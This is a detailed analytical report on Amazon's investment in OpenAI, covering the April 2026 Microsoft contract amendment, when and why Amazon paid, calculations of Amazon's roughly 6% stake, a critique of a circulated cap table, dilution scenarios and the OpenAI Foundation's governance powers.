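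OpenAI's payments to Microsoft became more predictable. Under the October terms, they would have stopped once the panel verified AGI. They now run through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do. The change benefits Microsoft if OpenAI reaches AGI before then, and OpenAI if it takes longer. OpenAI also gained the cap, but neither company gave its amount.

The amended contract may still contain terms that depend on AGI. In October, Microsoft had also obtained rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not mention these rights or the panel in April, so both may still exist.

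The new rule on the order of releases is hard to interpret. OpenAI must release its products on Azure before any other cloud, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Taken literally, this lets OpenAI release a product on another cloud first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support it. "Or" would make more sense than "and", and the contract may be clearer. The companies also did not announce how long Azure's head start lasts. A few hours would be worth little to Microsoft, but several months would put AWS at a disadvantage.

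### Which parts of the Amazon deal Microsoft could contest

Microsoft had no apparent grounds to challenge Amazon's purchase of shares. The companies' published terms did not restrict who could invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft acknowledged the new funding in the February statement. The $100 billion expansion of the AWS contract, including OpenAI's use of Trainium chips, was also safe from challenge. Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal four months earlier and confirmed in February that OpenAI could buy computing power elsewhere.

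Until April 27, the Stateful Runtime Environment was the part of the deal most open to challenge under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because OpenAI and AWS planned to run the models behind it on Amazon's infrastructure. The sale of Frontier through AWS was open to the same challenge wherever Frontier relied on that environment. The sale was also hard to reconcile with the promise to keep Frontier on Azure.

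The custom models for Amazon's own products raised a similar problem, though they attracted less attention. Microsoft's license was still exclusive in February. If Amazon's engineers received OpenAI's models and adapted them, rather than sending requests to models that OpenAI controlled, Microsoft could have argued that Amazon was getting its own license. The companies did not announce enough to show which arrangement they intended.

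Since the amendment, Microsoft can no longer object to any of these products on the ground that they run on AWS or use technology licensed only to Microsoft. It might still object to the order of release. OpenAI and AWS designed the Stateful Runtime Environment for Amazon's cloud, and if it counts as an OpenAI product, Microsoft could claim that Azure should have had it first. OpenAI could answer that the product belongs to both OpenAI and AWS, or that Azure lacks the necessary capabilities. Whether the amendment also released Amazon's money depends on the dates of the payments and on conditions that Amazon blacked out.

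### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft remains a major shareholder and can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It will probably also earn money when Amazon sells them. In February, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that their revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, and they announced no change to this in April.

Reports usually give the percentage as 20%. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) attributes the figure to market watchers, and Ammon News noted early in 2026 that neither company had ever confirmed it publicly. If the figure is right, OpenAI owes Microsoft $20 of every $100 of revenue from sales through AWS, until it reaches the cap. The companies have not explained whether this revenue is the full price that the customer pays or only what Amazon passes on to OpenAI.

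Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2026, according to its annual filing, as reported in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026). That is about twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had paid by then toward its promised $13 billion investment. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales that year, according to the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. The estimate is rough because it assumes that Microsoft's AI business kept growing at the 123% a year reported for March.

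*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revenue from OpenAI then rose to $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's total. The quarterly average in the previous fiscal year was $6 billion, so OpenAI's move to other clouds has not reduced what it pays Microsoft. But Microsoft does not separate the revenue share from OpenAI's purchases of computing power on Azure, so the increase may come mostly from those purchases. The figure also leaves out any business that Azure has lost to AWS since April, because customers who buy OpenAI's models on Azure pay Microsoft directly.

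OpenAI's order for an additional $250 billion of Azure services also still stands, as 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported at the end of October.

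## Establishing what was paid, when and why

Amazon reported its payments to OpenAI in two quarterly filings. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to March 31 covers the first $15 billion, and the 10-Q of July 31 covers the rest. 钛媒体's Chinese summary of the July filing and PYMNTS's English one agree on the amounts. Both summaries date the payments only by accounting period, so more precise dates have to come from other evidence.

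| Amount | Period reported by Amazon | Shares at the February price | Likely date | Basis for the likely date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | First quarter | 21.8 million | March 31 | Amazon had agreed to pay on that day |
| $13.7 billion | Second quarter | About 19.9 million | May or June | Inference from Amazon's filing of April 30 |
| $21.3 billion | After June 30 | About 31 million | July 27 to 31 | People familiar with the deal, cited by the Financial Times |

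The $15 billion payment has the most certain date. Amazon had committed to making it on March 31, the last day of the first quarter, so even one day's delay would have moved it into the second quarter.

The $13.7 billion payment is harder to date. In the passage Calcbench quoted from the April filing, Amazon described the whole $35 billion as shares it had agreed to buy and did not mention having bought any of them. In July, Amazon reported a payment made after the quarter ended, so it would probably have done the same in April if it had already paid the $13.7 billion. That makes May or June more likely.

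### The week of the last payment

The Financial Times reported on Saturday, August 1 that OpenAI had received the last of the money "this week", according to 张's summary. 环球网's summary, *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), attributes this to people familiar with the transaction. Since Amazon had already reported the payment in a filing on Friday, July 31, the money must have arrived between Monday, July 27 and that Friday. The filing alone places the payment in July, so reports that give August are wrong.

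The commitment letter also makes it possible to estimate when Amazon decided to pay. A voluntary purchase took place six business days after Amazon gave notice, so for a payment between July 27 and July 31, Amazon would have given notice between July 17 and July 23. The notice could have gone out earlier if OpenAI used its right to postpone the purchase for regulatory reasons, and the two companies could also agree on another date.

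### Did OpenAI's listing plans force Amazon to pay?

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on June 8, 2026. It did not disclose the size or terms of the offering and had not decided on a timetable, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). "It may be a while," the company wrote, because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. It filed anyway to have the "option to go public sooner if that ends up being best" (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*).

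Before the filing, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion and could list as early as September. By August 1, the expected listing date had moved to 2027, according to 环球网. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026.

A planned listing could oblige Amazon to pay before OpenAI's shares began trading, so reports that OpenAI had not gone public do not by themselves show that Amazon paid voluntarily. Payment was due once four weeks had passed since OpenAI's notice and five business days had passed since OpenAI published its S-1.

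OpenAI's listing plans cannot have forced Amazon to make the $13.7 billion payment by June 30, whatever OpenAI had published by then. OpenAI could not give notice until it had filed confidentially. If it filed on June 8 and gave notice the same day, the four weeks would have ended on July 6, after Amazon had paid.

The $21.3 billion could have fallen due by July 31 only if OpenAI had made an S-1 public by July 24, which is very unlikely. Companies usually publish an S-1 a few weeks before they start selling shares, and OpenAI's listing was by then expected in 2027. Publication would also have been major news, because an S-1 contains detailed accounts and OpenAI had never published any. Yet press coverage of Amazon's last payment still described OpenAI by its March valuation and an expected listing date. The Financial Times also reported that the listing condition had not been met, although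 it may have meant only that OpenAI's shares were not yet trading.

### Did OpenAI reach the secret milestone?

The other event that could force Amazon to pay was the Mandatory Funding Event, the milestone that Amazon blacked out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had not reached it, although Drecksler assumed it had.

The claim probably comes from the Financial Times's own reporting, although 环球网 presented it as something Amazon had disclosed in its filing. The Information's report on the filing noted that Amazon had not specified why it made the remaining investment, according to PYMNTS. 钛媒体's summary covers the payments, the conversion into common stock and the lock-up, but does not mention the milestone either.

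The size of Amazon's second-quarter purchase also makes it look voluntary. Once OpenAI reached the milestone, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares at once, but in that quarter it bought $13.7 billion worth and left $21.3 billion for later.

This argument could be wrong if the words Amazon blacked out at the end of the milestone clause limited how much it had to buy at first, or if a legal limit on the purchase held back some of the shares. But no report mentions such a legal limit, and both possibilities require OpenAI to have reached the milestone by June, contrary to the Financial Times's account.

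The argument from size does not apply to the $21.3 billion payment, which covered all the remaining shares. Amazon could have bought some shares voluntarily in the spring and then been required to buy the rest in July. If so, OpenAI would have reached the milestone between about July 16 and July 24, because it had two business days to notify Amazon, which then had five to pay.

Amazon's silence is weak evidence that OpenAI had not met the milestone. Amazon had told the SEC that the milestone's definition was not material, so it might not have announced that OpenAI had met it. OpenAI's silence is stronger evidence, because the company would have had good reason to publicize a technical breakthrough. The milestone could also have been a commercial target, but ChatGPT had not yet reached one obvious threshold, 1 billion weekly users. It was only approaching that number on July 29, seven months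 later than OpenAI had first projected, as PYMNTS noted.

Amazon therefore almost certainly chose to pay the $13.7 billion and probably chose to pay the $21.3 billion. The conclusion about the larger payment depends mainly on reporting by the Financial Times.

### The role of the Microsoft amendment

The only explanation for the timing from people with knowledge of the deal is that Amazon did not agree to invest the full amount until OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract in April. 张 cites these unnamed people from the Financial Times.

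Amazon signed the commitment letter in February, so it was already committed before April. The sources presumably meant that it was unwilling to pay *voluntarily* while Microsoft might still sue.

This reading of the account fits the known dates. Amazon paid the first $15 billion on or about March 31, while the dispute was still open, but it had already agreed to that date. OpenAI and Microsoft announced their amendment on Monday, April 27. If Amazon had given notice that day, the purchase would have followed on May 5, after the normal six business days. As far as the filings show, Amazon bought none of the other shares before the amendment.

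Amazon also had good reason to hold back the $35 billion while OpenAI's most important commercial promises to it were in dispute.

The April amendment freed AWS to sell OpenAI's models. Both Chinese summaries, 张 and 环球网, wrongly say that it allowed AWS to supply OpenAI with computing power, which AWS was already doing under the November 2025 contract.

The blacked-out parts of the letter may contain a more direct link. The "certain conditions" in the February press release from Amazon and OpenAI may have included the two secret closing conditions headed "Commercial Agreements". One of these could have required that AWS be free to sell the planned services, which Microsoft's April concessions would have satisfied. This would explain why the companies expected the money within months although OpenAI's listing date was uncertain. This is a guess, and Jassy's remark on CNBC that the money depended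 on "milestones" suggests otherwise.

Even if the Financial Times's sources are right, they explain only why Amazon did not pay before the end of April. Amazon made its last payment three months after the amendment, and it could have waited much longer.

### Why Amazon might have paid early

Amazon had financial reasons to wait before paying, possibly until the end of 2028. If it could earn 4% a year on its cash, keeping the $35 billion from the end of July 2026 until then would have brought in more than $3 billion. Waiting would also have let Amazon keep its money if OpenAI got into serious trouble.

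Neither Amazon nor the people cited by the Financial Times have explained why Amazon gave them up. The explanations below are inferences from the contract and the two companies' circumstances.

Amazon did not need to hurry to buy before a listing made the shares more expensive, because the letter guaranteed it the February price in any case. OpenAI's November round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, makes that price look cheap, but Amazon could still have bought at the February price in November. In June, there was also little sign of a higher price. Wheatley reported that OpenAI was planning to let employees sell shares at its current valuation, which was still the $852 billion of the March round.

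The fixed price does explain the early payment if Amazon was worried about losing its right to buy, which would have ended if the Joint Collaboration Agreement ended. Nothing in the published text would make Amazon give back shares it had already bought. Amazon may have valued that security after a lawsuit had threatened the partnership for months.

OpenAI was still losing money and wanted to stay private for longer, but a later listing would also postpone its right to demand Amazon's $35 billion. A voluntary payment solved that problem and gave OpenAI one less reason to rush its IPO, so it had a strong motive to ask for the money. It could not insist on payment unless it had reached the milestone, so Amazon may have received something in return, though no such concession is known.

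*Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes the investment as a way for Amazon to trade capital for AI computing demand and cloud growth. This is a journalist's interpretation, but Amazon did depend on OpenAI as a customer. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, Jassy said in February that Amazon had already included the partnership in its projections when it announced $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. If OpenAI had run short of money, Amazon could have been left with data centers and chips planned partly for OpenAI. However, OpenAI had already signed its contracts with AWS, and the companies announced no larger order in return for the early payment.

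Amazon may have expected to have to pay soon anyway. In the second quarter, it would have been reasonable to expect this within months, given reports of a listing as early as September. Waiting would then have gained Amazon little. At 4% a year, three months' interest on $13.7 billion is about $137 million, a small price for goodwill with a major customer. This explanation fits the $21.3 billion less well, because by the end of July the listing was not expected until 2027. Amazon may still have expected OpenAI to reach the milestone soon, and it knew how the milestone was defined.

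**Confidence in OpenAI.** Jassy told CNBC in February that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners, we believe, long term", in remarks that Amazon republished. An investor with that view would worry less about losing the chance to back out. The remark explains why Amazon wanted the shares, but not the July timing.

The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI wanted the cash, Amazon wanted a well-funded customer, and the Microsoft amendment removed the main reason to delay payment. This also explains why Amazon paid in two steps, since it could have paid part of the money once the dispute was over and the rest as OpenAI's listing came to look further off. The size of the smaller payment, $13.7 billion, remains unexplained. It is not a round sum, and it does not match the price of a round number of shares, since 20 million would have cost almost $13.8 billion. Amazon may have based the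 amount on OpenAI's spending needs, a regulatory limit or its own financing plans.

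## Calculating Amazon's share of OpenAI

The press puts Amazon's stake at about 5%, a figure Amazon would not comment on. The commitment letter gives the number of shares Amazon agreed to buy. Combined with OpenAI's valuation, that number implies a stake of about 5.9%.

### From the number of shares to a percentage

Amazon committed $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares, which works out to $687.6869 each. The published letter does not include this price. Amazon had already bought 21,812,252 shares at the same price, so it now has 72,707,506 shares, for which it paid about $600 less than $50 billion in total.

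OpenAI does not publish its total number of shares. Its post-money valuation after the March round was $852 billion, which at $687.6869 a share implies about 1.239 billion shares. Amazon's 72.7 million shares are 5.87% of that total. Dividing $50 billion by $852 billion gives the same answer because the share price cancels out.

This calculation assumes that each of Amazon's preferred shares converts into one common share, as is usually the case when a company first issues such stock. It also assumes that the valuation covers all of OpenAI's shares, including those that employees have a right to but do not yet own. Young companies normally calculate their valuations this way.

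Figures from SoftBank support the second assumption. Its OpenAI shares were worth $79.6 billion on March 31, 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Adding the further $30 billion that SoftBank had promised gives $109.6 billion, or 12.9% of $852 billion. In *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), SoftBank Group expected to own "approximately 13%" once it had paid everything. If OpenAI had many more shares than its valuation implies, SoftBank's percentage would be lower.

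Amazon's percentage rose with each of its own payments and has fallen slightly since. SoftBank's payments also affect it because they create new shares. SoftBank paid $10 billion on April 1, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and another $10 billion on July 1. It planned to pay the last $10 billion on October 1, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The table below assumes that SoftBank kept to this plan and that all other investors in the March round paid by March 31.

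| Date in 2026 | Paid by Amazon so far | Amazon's shares | Amazon's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | $15 billion | 21.8 million | 1.9% |
| June 30 | $28.7 billion | 41.7 million | 3.5% |
| July 31 | $50 billion | 72.7 million | 5.9% |
| November 12 | $50 billion | 72.7 million | 5.8% |

If Nvidia paid its promised $30 billion after March, Amazon's stake was slightly larger than shown until that payment. The small drop in November comes from OpenAI's latest funding round. By November 12, OpenAI had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which gave the new investors about 1.2% of the company.

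### Why the press says about 5%

The 5% figure comes from the Financial Times. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* also cites the newspaper for "a roughly 5% stake", so the figure is not a translation error in the Chinese summaries. Normal rounding does not explain it either, because 5.87% rounds to 6%.

For Amazon to own exactly 5%, OpenAI would need to have about 1.454 billion shares, which is 215 million (17%) more than the March valuation implies.

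OpenAI could not plausibly have issued that many shares between March and the end of July. At the March price they would have been worth $148 billion, more than the whole $122 billion round. OpenAI can also issue shares outside a funding round, by granting them to employees or using them to buy other companies, such as Astral, a maker of programming tools that it had agreed to acquire by the time of the March round, according to Verdict. But even a stake of 5.5%, the lowest that would round to 6%, would have required 83 million additional shares, worth $57 billion at the March price.

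A different way of counting might account for the gap. Companies count their shares in several ways:

- *Issued shares* are those that somebody already owns.
- A *fully diluted* count adds the shares that would exist if everyone used their options and warrants, which are rights to acquire new shares on set terms.
- Some counts also include shares that the company has set aside for future employees but not yet promised to anyone.

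Counting only issued shares would make Amazon's percentage larger. If 100 million of the 1,239 million shares were unexercised employee options, Amazon would own 72.7 million of 1,139 million issued shares, or 6.4%. To get 5%, the Financial Times or its sources would have had to count 215 million shares that the valuation leaves out, such as a very large reserve for future employees. This is possible, but SoftBank would then own only 11%, not the 13% it announced.

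Verdict gives OpenAI's target valuation as $730 billion, "or $840bn fully diluted". The $110 billion difference equals the new money announced in February, so $840 billion is the post-money valuation OpenAI expected at that time. The phrase "fully diluted" is therefore not evidence of such a reserve of options and warrants.

Unpaid shares do not explain the figure either. SoftBank still owed $10 billion at the end of July, and excluding the shares it had not yet paid for raises Amazon's stake from 5.87% to 5.94%.

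The 5% is therefore more likely to come from loose arithmetic than from a different share count. Somebody may have dropped the decimals from 5.87%, or rounded up the 4.66% in an unofficial ownership table that had circulated since April. Or they may have divided Amazon's $50 billion by $1 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was reportedly aiming for in a stock market listing. That would be a mistake, because Amazon bought its shares at a lower valuation, so its holding would be worth more than $50 billion at $1 trillion. Unless OpenAI publishes a share count that shows otherwise, "about 6%" is the better round figure.

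### Who owns the rest

OpenAI's owners have published figures at different times and in different forms. Comparing them requires a common basis, which here is the 1.239 billion shares after the March round, including those that investors had promised to buy but not yet paid for.

The last clearly dated figure for Microsoft's stake is the roughly 27% it announced in October 2025. That percentage counted everyone's shares ("inclusive of all owners", in the copy of the statement on invest24). Microsoft still gave about 27% in its quarterly report for the end of December, according to Game Industry Library (2026). The March round then reduced each existing shareholder's percentage to 730/852, or 85.7%, of what it had been, which leaves Microsoft with about 23%.

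Microsoft also bought shares in the March round, but neither company has said how many. Each $1 billion invested would add 0.12 percentage points to Microsoft's stake. The total Microsoft had paid toward its $13 billion commitment to OpenAI rose from $11.7 billion in December to $11.9 billion in June. If this total includes the March purchase, it barely changed Microsoft's stake.

CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a newer Polish article on Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, gives Microsoft's current stake as 27%, worth $135 billion, rather than 23%. These are probably old figures, since they match Microsoft's announcement of October 2025. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 27% stake would be worth $230 billion. To still hold 27% after the March round, Microsoft would have had to buy about $33 billion of shares in it, more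 than Nvidia or SoftBank bought.

OpenAI announced in February that the stake held by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, was worth "over $180 billion" at the new share price. A stake worth exactly $180 billion would be 262 million shares, or 21.1% of the company. The stake was probably worth less than $190 billion, or 22.3% of the company, because otherwise OpenAI would have written "over $190 billion".

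Nvidia paid $30 billion for 3.5% of OpenAI, not counting any shares it already had. The investors who joined in March, after the February announcement, paid a total of $12 billion for a combined 1.4%.

The only figure for the share held by current and former employees, about 20%, comes from the unofficial ownership table summarized in Wallstreetcn's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* (2026). The table below compares the estimates with the numbers from that unofficial table.

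| Owner | Estimated stake after the March round | Source and date of the underlying figure | Unofficial table, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 23%, plus its March purchase | Microsoft's statement of October 28, 2025, copied by invest24 | 26.79% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 21% to 22% | OpenAI, February 27, 2026 | 25.8% |
| SoftBank | 12.9% | SoftBank Group, February 27, 2026, and Quartz for the value on March 31 | 11.66% |
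| Amazon | 5.9% | Amazon, February 27, 2026 | 4.66% |
| Nvidia | At least 3.5% | OpenAI, February 27, 2026 | 3.47% |
| Employees, current and former | About 20%, unconfirmed | Wallstreetcn, April 4, 2026 | About 20% |
| All others | About 13% | What remains | About 8% |

The last two rows, which together make up about a third of OpenAI, are the least reliable. The split between them depends on the unconfirmed 20%, and any error in the other rows changes the remainder. The order of the largest owners is more certain. Amazon ranks fourth among the companies and institutions, with about a quarter of Microsoft's percentage and less than half of SoftBank's. Votes and board seats do not have to match these ownership percentages.

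### The ownership table of April 2026

A capitalization table, or cap table, lists a company's owners and their shares. An alleged cap table for OpenAI began circulating online just as the March round closed. It was labeled "estimated/reconstructed — not an official disclosure", according to The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026), although headlines called it leaked and Wallstreetcn passed on the opinion of the website Celebrity Net Worth that it "looks authentic". Several of its numbers conflict with what the companies have published.

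The Foundation's 25.8% stake would be worth about $220 billion at the March valuation. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had valued the stake at "over $180 billion", and the share price had not changed since. The Foundation would have needed almost $40 billion of additional shares to make up the difference.

The 26.79% figure for Microsoft is almost the same as its stake before the round. To hold that much after the round, Microsoft would have had to invest about $31 billion in March.

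Whoever made the table probably made both errors by multiplying percentages from before the round by the valuation after it. 25.8% of the $730 billion pre-money valuation is $188 billion, which fits OpenAI's "over $180 billion", and Microsoft's 26.79% fits the 27% it reported for December. Using the later valuation would overstate the combined value of the two holdings by about $64 billion.

The table understates SoftBank's stake by about $10 billion. It lists the stake at $99.3 billion and its cost at $64.6 billion, a gain of $34.7 billion. But SoftBank's accounts already showed a gain of $45 billion on March 31, before it had bought any of the new shares, and buying more at the current price does not reduce an earlier gain. The table also counts the whole $64.6 billion as spent, though SoftBank had paid only $44.6 billion by April 1. Reports of the table differ too. The VC Corner's version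 gives SoftBank 11.75% and a gain of $50 billion.

The table's 4.66% for Amazon matches no stage of its investment. At the March valuation, that stake would be worth $39.7 billion, but Amazon had by then paid $15 billion of the $50 billion it had promised. The table should have listed about 1.9% if it counted only shares already paid for, or 5.9% if it also counted promised shares. Since it includes SoftBank's promised money, it should have used 5.9% for Amazon.

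The share counts are further off than the percentages. The table gives the Foundation 2.6 billion shares, more than twice the number that Amazon's price implies for the whole company. If 2.6 billion shares were 25.8% of OpenAI, there would be about 10 billion in all, each worth about $85, but Amazon had just agreed to pay almost $688 per share. OpenAI could have split its shares, but a split would increase everyone's count in proportion and leave the percentages unchanged.

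Only Nvidia's 3.47% is close to the share calculated from the published figures. But the table lists Nvidia's holding as worth $29.6 billion, slightly less than the $30.1 billion it cost. Nvidia paid the round's price for nearly all its shares, so at the round's valuation they should have been worth at least what they cost.

The table may still be roughly right about owners who have published nothing. For example, it lists the venture capital firm Sound Ventures at 0.15%, for an investment of about $30 million. But such entries cannot be checked, and the errors in the larger ones are a reason for caution.

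### How new shares would dilute Amazon

Amazon's stake will shrink further whenever OpenAI issues shares to others, which is most likely to happen in an IPO. OpenAI will be ready for one in 2027, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026).

Any example calculation of Amazon's share has to start from the number of shares after the November round. If the $1.25 trillion valuation included the $15 billion raised by November 12, OpenAI's existing 1,239 million shares were worth $1,235 billion, or about $997 each. On that assumption, the new investors received about 15 million shares, bringing the total to 1,254 million and Amazon's stake to 5.80%. This excludes any shares OpenAI has issued to employees beyond those in the March count.

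The effect of new shares depends partly on their price. Amazon's protection against dilution, a cut in the conversion price of its preferred shares, would normally apply only if OpenAI sold new shares for less than the $687.69 that Amazon paid. A common formula in venture capital, though not necessarily OpenAI's, multiplies the old conversion price by

(A + B) / (A + C)

where A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number that the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number that the company actually issues.

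Suppose that OpenAI ran into trouble before its listing and raised $60 billion privately at $500 a share. A is 1,254 million, C is 120 million, and B is 87 million, the number of shares the same money would have bought at $687.69. (A + B) / (A + C) is then 0.976, which lowers the conversion price to about $671. Amazon's 72.7 million preferred shares would convert into 74.5 million common shares.

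Without the adjustment, the sale would cut Amazon's stake from 5.80% to 5.29%. If Amazon and everyone else who bought in the March round received the adjustment, Amazon would have 5.40%, so the adjustment would make up for only about a fifth of the dilution.

If OpenAI listed at a higher price, Amazon's preferred shares would normally become common shares without any adjustment. The calculation already treats them as converted, so only issuing new shares would change Amazon's percentage.

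Suppose OpenAI lists at $1,000 a share, close to the November price, and sells $60 billion of new stock. The banks that manage an IPO usually have an option to sell up to 15% more shares than planned, and companies often set up a new employee share plan at the same time. The table adds these in turn. The amounts are invented for the example.

| Step | New shares | Total shares | Amazon's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
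| Before the listing | None | 1,254 million | 5.80% |
| OpenAI sells $60 billion of new stock | 60 million | 1,314 million | 5.53% |
| The banks use their option in full | 9 million | 1,323 million | 5.50% |
| OpenAI creates shares for a new employee plan | 50 million | 1,373 million | 5.30% |

Amazon has 72.7 million shares at every step. To keep its 5.80% stake after the sale of the first 60 million new shares, it would have to buy about 3.5 million of them for $3.5 billion.

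A lower share price would also dilute Amazon more. At $800 a share, OpenAI would have to issue 75 million shares to raise the same $60 billion, and Amazon's stake would fall to 5.47% instead of 5.53%. Employees and early investors could sell their own shares in the listing without diluting Amazon, because those shares already exist. At $1,000 a share, OpenAI would have to issue about $200 billion of new stock before Amazon's stake fell to 5%.

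## Judging how much influence the stake gives Amazon

Amazon owns about 6% of OpenAI Group PBC, but the OpenAI Foundation, not investors, appoints the company's directors, however small the Foundation's own stake becomes. Amazon's influence therefore has to come from contract rights, most of them unpublished, and from its business with OpenAI.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, described its powers in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27. The Foundation holds Class N common stock, a special type of share. As long as it does, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon together own about 42% of OpenAI, but even with 80% they could not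 appoint a director without the Foundation.

OpenAI Group PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- sell the company or its material assets;
- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares with a vote in the election of directors, with an exception for one class, Class B common stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the holder of the Class N stock.

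Cloud contracts, prices and sales of ordinary shares to investors are not on this list. The Foundation could still influence decisions about them through the directors it appoints.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, but he supervises charities under state law and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan. An Amazon takeover of OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent, and the attorney general would be told of the plan in advance.

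The Foundation is less separate from the company than this suggests, because the two boards have largely the same members. DeepLearning.AI noted this overlap in *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. The memorandum requires only that the chair of the safety and security committee and, within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director not sit on the company's board.

The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, may attend all meetings of the company's board. On safety and security, that board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

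Suppose AWS is about to offer a new OpenAI model and the committee concludes that the model makes cyberattacks too easy. The committee can halt the release, and the directors may not object that Amazon or OpenAI would lose sales. But its authority covers only safety and security, so it could not cancel OpenAI's contract with AWS over the speed or price of Trainium chips.

### Amazon's rights as a shareholder

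Neither the 8-K nor the commitment letter mentions an Amazon director or board observer. An observer attends board meetings without voting. Microsoft had one at OpenAI from late 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Amazon may still have a similar right, because the documents most likely to grant one are unpublished.

The memorandum does not bar Amazon executives from becoming directors. Most directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on the audit, compensation and nominating committees. An executive of a major supplier would probably not qualify as independent, but the Foundation could appoint one to a seat that does not require independence.

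Amazon's published commitment letter refers to several documents that bear on its rights:

| Document | What the letter reveals | What such documents usually contain |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of designation for the Series C stock | It covers two types of share, Series C and Series C-NV, and sets the conversion price | Voting rights and the order of repayment |
| "IRA", probably an investors' rights agreement | Amazon had to join it, and it defines a sale of the company | Regular financial information and a right to buy shares in later rounds |
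| Investment letter of February 27, 2026 | Only OpenAI and Amazon's subsidiary are parties to it, and both made promises in it | Special terms for one large investor |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Amazon and OpenAI have had it since May 23, 2023 | Rules for handling each other's confidential information |

The certificate of designation should be the easiest document to obtain, because Delaware companies have to file such certificates with the state, which sells copies. Press coverage of the deal has not described this one.

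Amazon's shares probably carry some votes. Amazon bought the plain Series C, not the shares marked "NV", which most likely means "nonvoting". In its April quarterly report, Amazon (2026) called its Anthropic shares "nonvoting preferred stock" but its OpenAI shares "preferred stock". Shareholders of a Delaware company typically vote on mergers and changes to the charter.

Amazon is less likely to have a vote on directors, though the memorandum leaves some doubt. It describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. The exception for Class B stock also suggests that this class has some role in elections. If Amazon's shares convert into Class B stock, Amazon might have a say in removing directors, but only in proportion to its small stake.

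Amazon would have much more weight if the Series C shareholders voted separately. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would specifically harm its rights. If everyone in the $122 billion round bought Series C or Series C-NV shares at the same price, Amazon owns about 41% of them, and Nvidia and SoftBank own about 25% each. Amazon and either of the other two would together have a majority. A separate vote would help Amazon protect the terms of its shares, but would not let it run the company.

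The stake is also large enough for Amazon to sue on its own to enforce the duty of OpenAI's directors to weigh the public purpose alongside profit. As long as OpenAI has no listed shares, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company, alone or together, can bring such a suit. Amazon has passed that threshold on its own since its second payment at the latest.

The investment letter is the biggest unknown. Amazon could have refused to buy shares if OpenAI had seriously broken its promises in the letter, and OpenAI could have refused to sell if Amazon had broken one section of it. Large investors use such letters to get an observer seat, extra information or early warning of a takeover bid. In return, a company might ask for limits on buying more shares or on using confidential information. Nothing public shows which of these terms, if any, Amazon and OpenAI agreed on.

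Amazon's accounts are consistent with it being a passive investor, but they are only weak evidence. Under US rules, a company with significant influence over another normally uses the equity method, which means reporting its share of the other company's profits and losses. Microsoft does this for OpenAI, but Amazon does not. Amazon also stated in April that it was not OpenAI's "primary beneficiary", which broadly means that it does not direct OpenAI's most important activities. However, the equity method applies only to common stock and shares that closely resemble it, so Amazon might not have had to use it even with considerable influence.

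In the commitment letter, the parties agreed that no investor, "including Microsoft Corporation, SoftBank Group Corp., NVIDIA Corporation or the Holder" (Amazon's subsidiary), counts as an affiliate of OpenAI merely because of its investment. This clause settles only what "affiliate" means in that contract, and regulators and courts can reach their own view of who influences whom.

### Influence through business

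Amazon supplies OpenAI with computing power, sells OpenAI's products and plans to use customized versions of its models. Amazon's third-quarter results, published in October, list several OpenAI models added to Bedrock and a new AWS agreement with OpenAI, but not the agreement's terms (Amazon, 2026).

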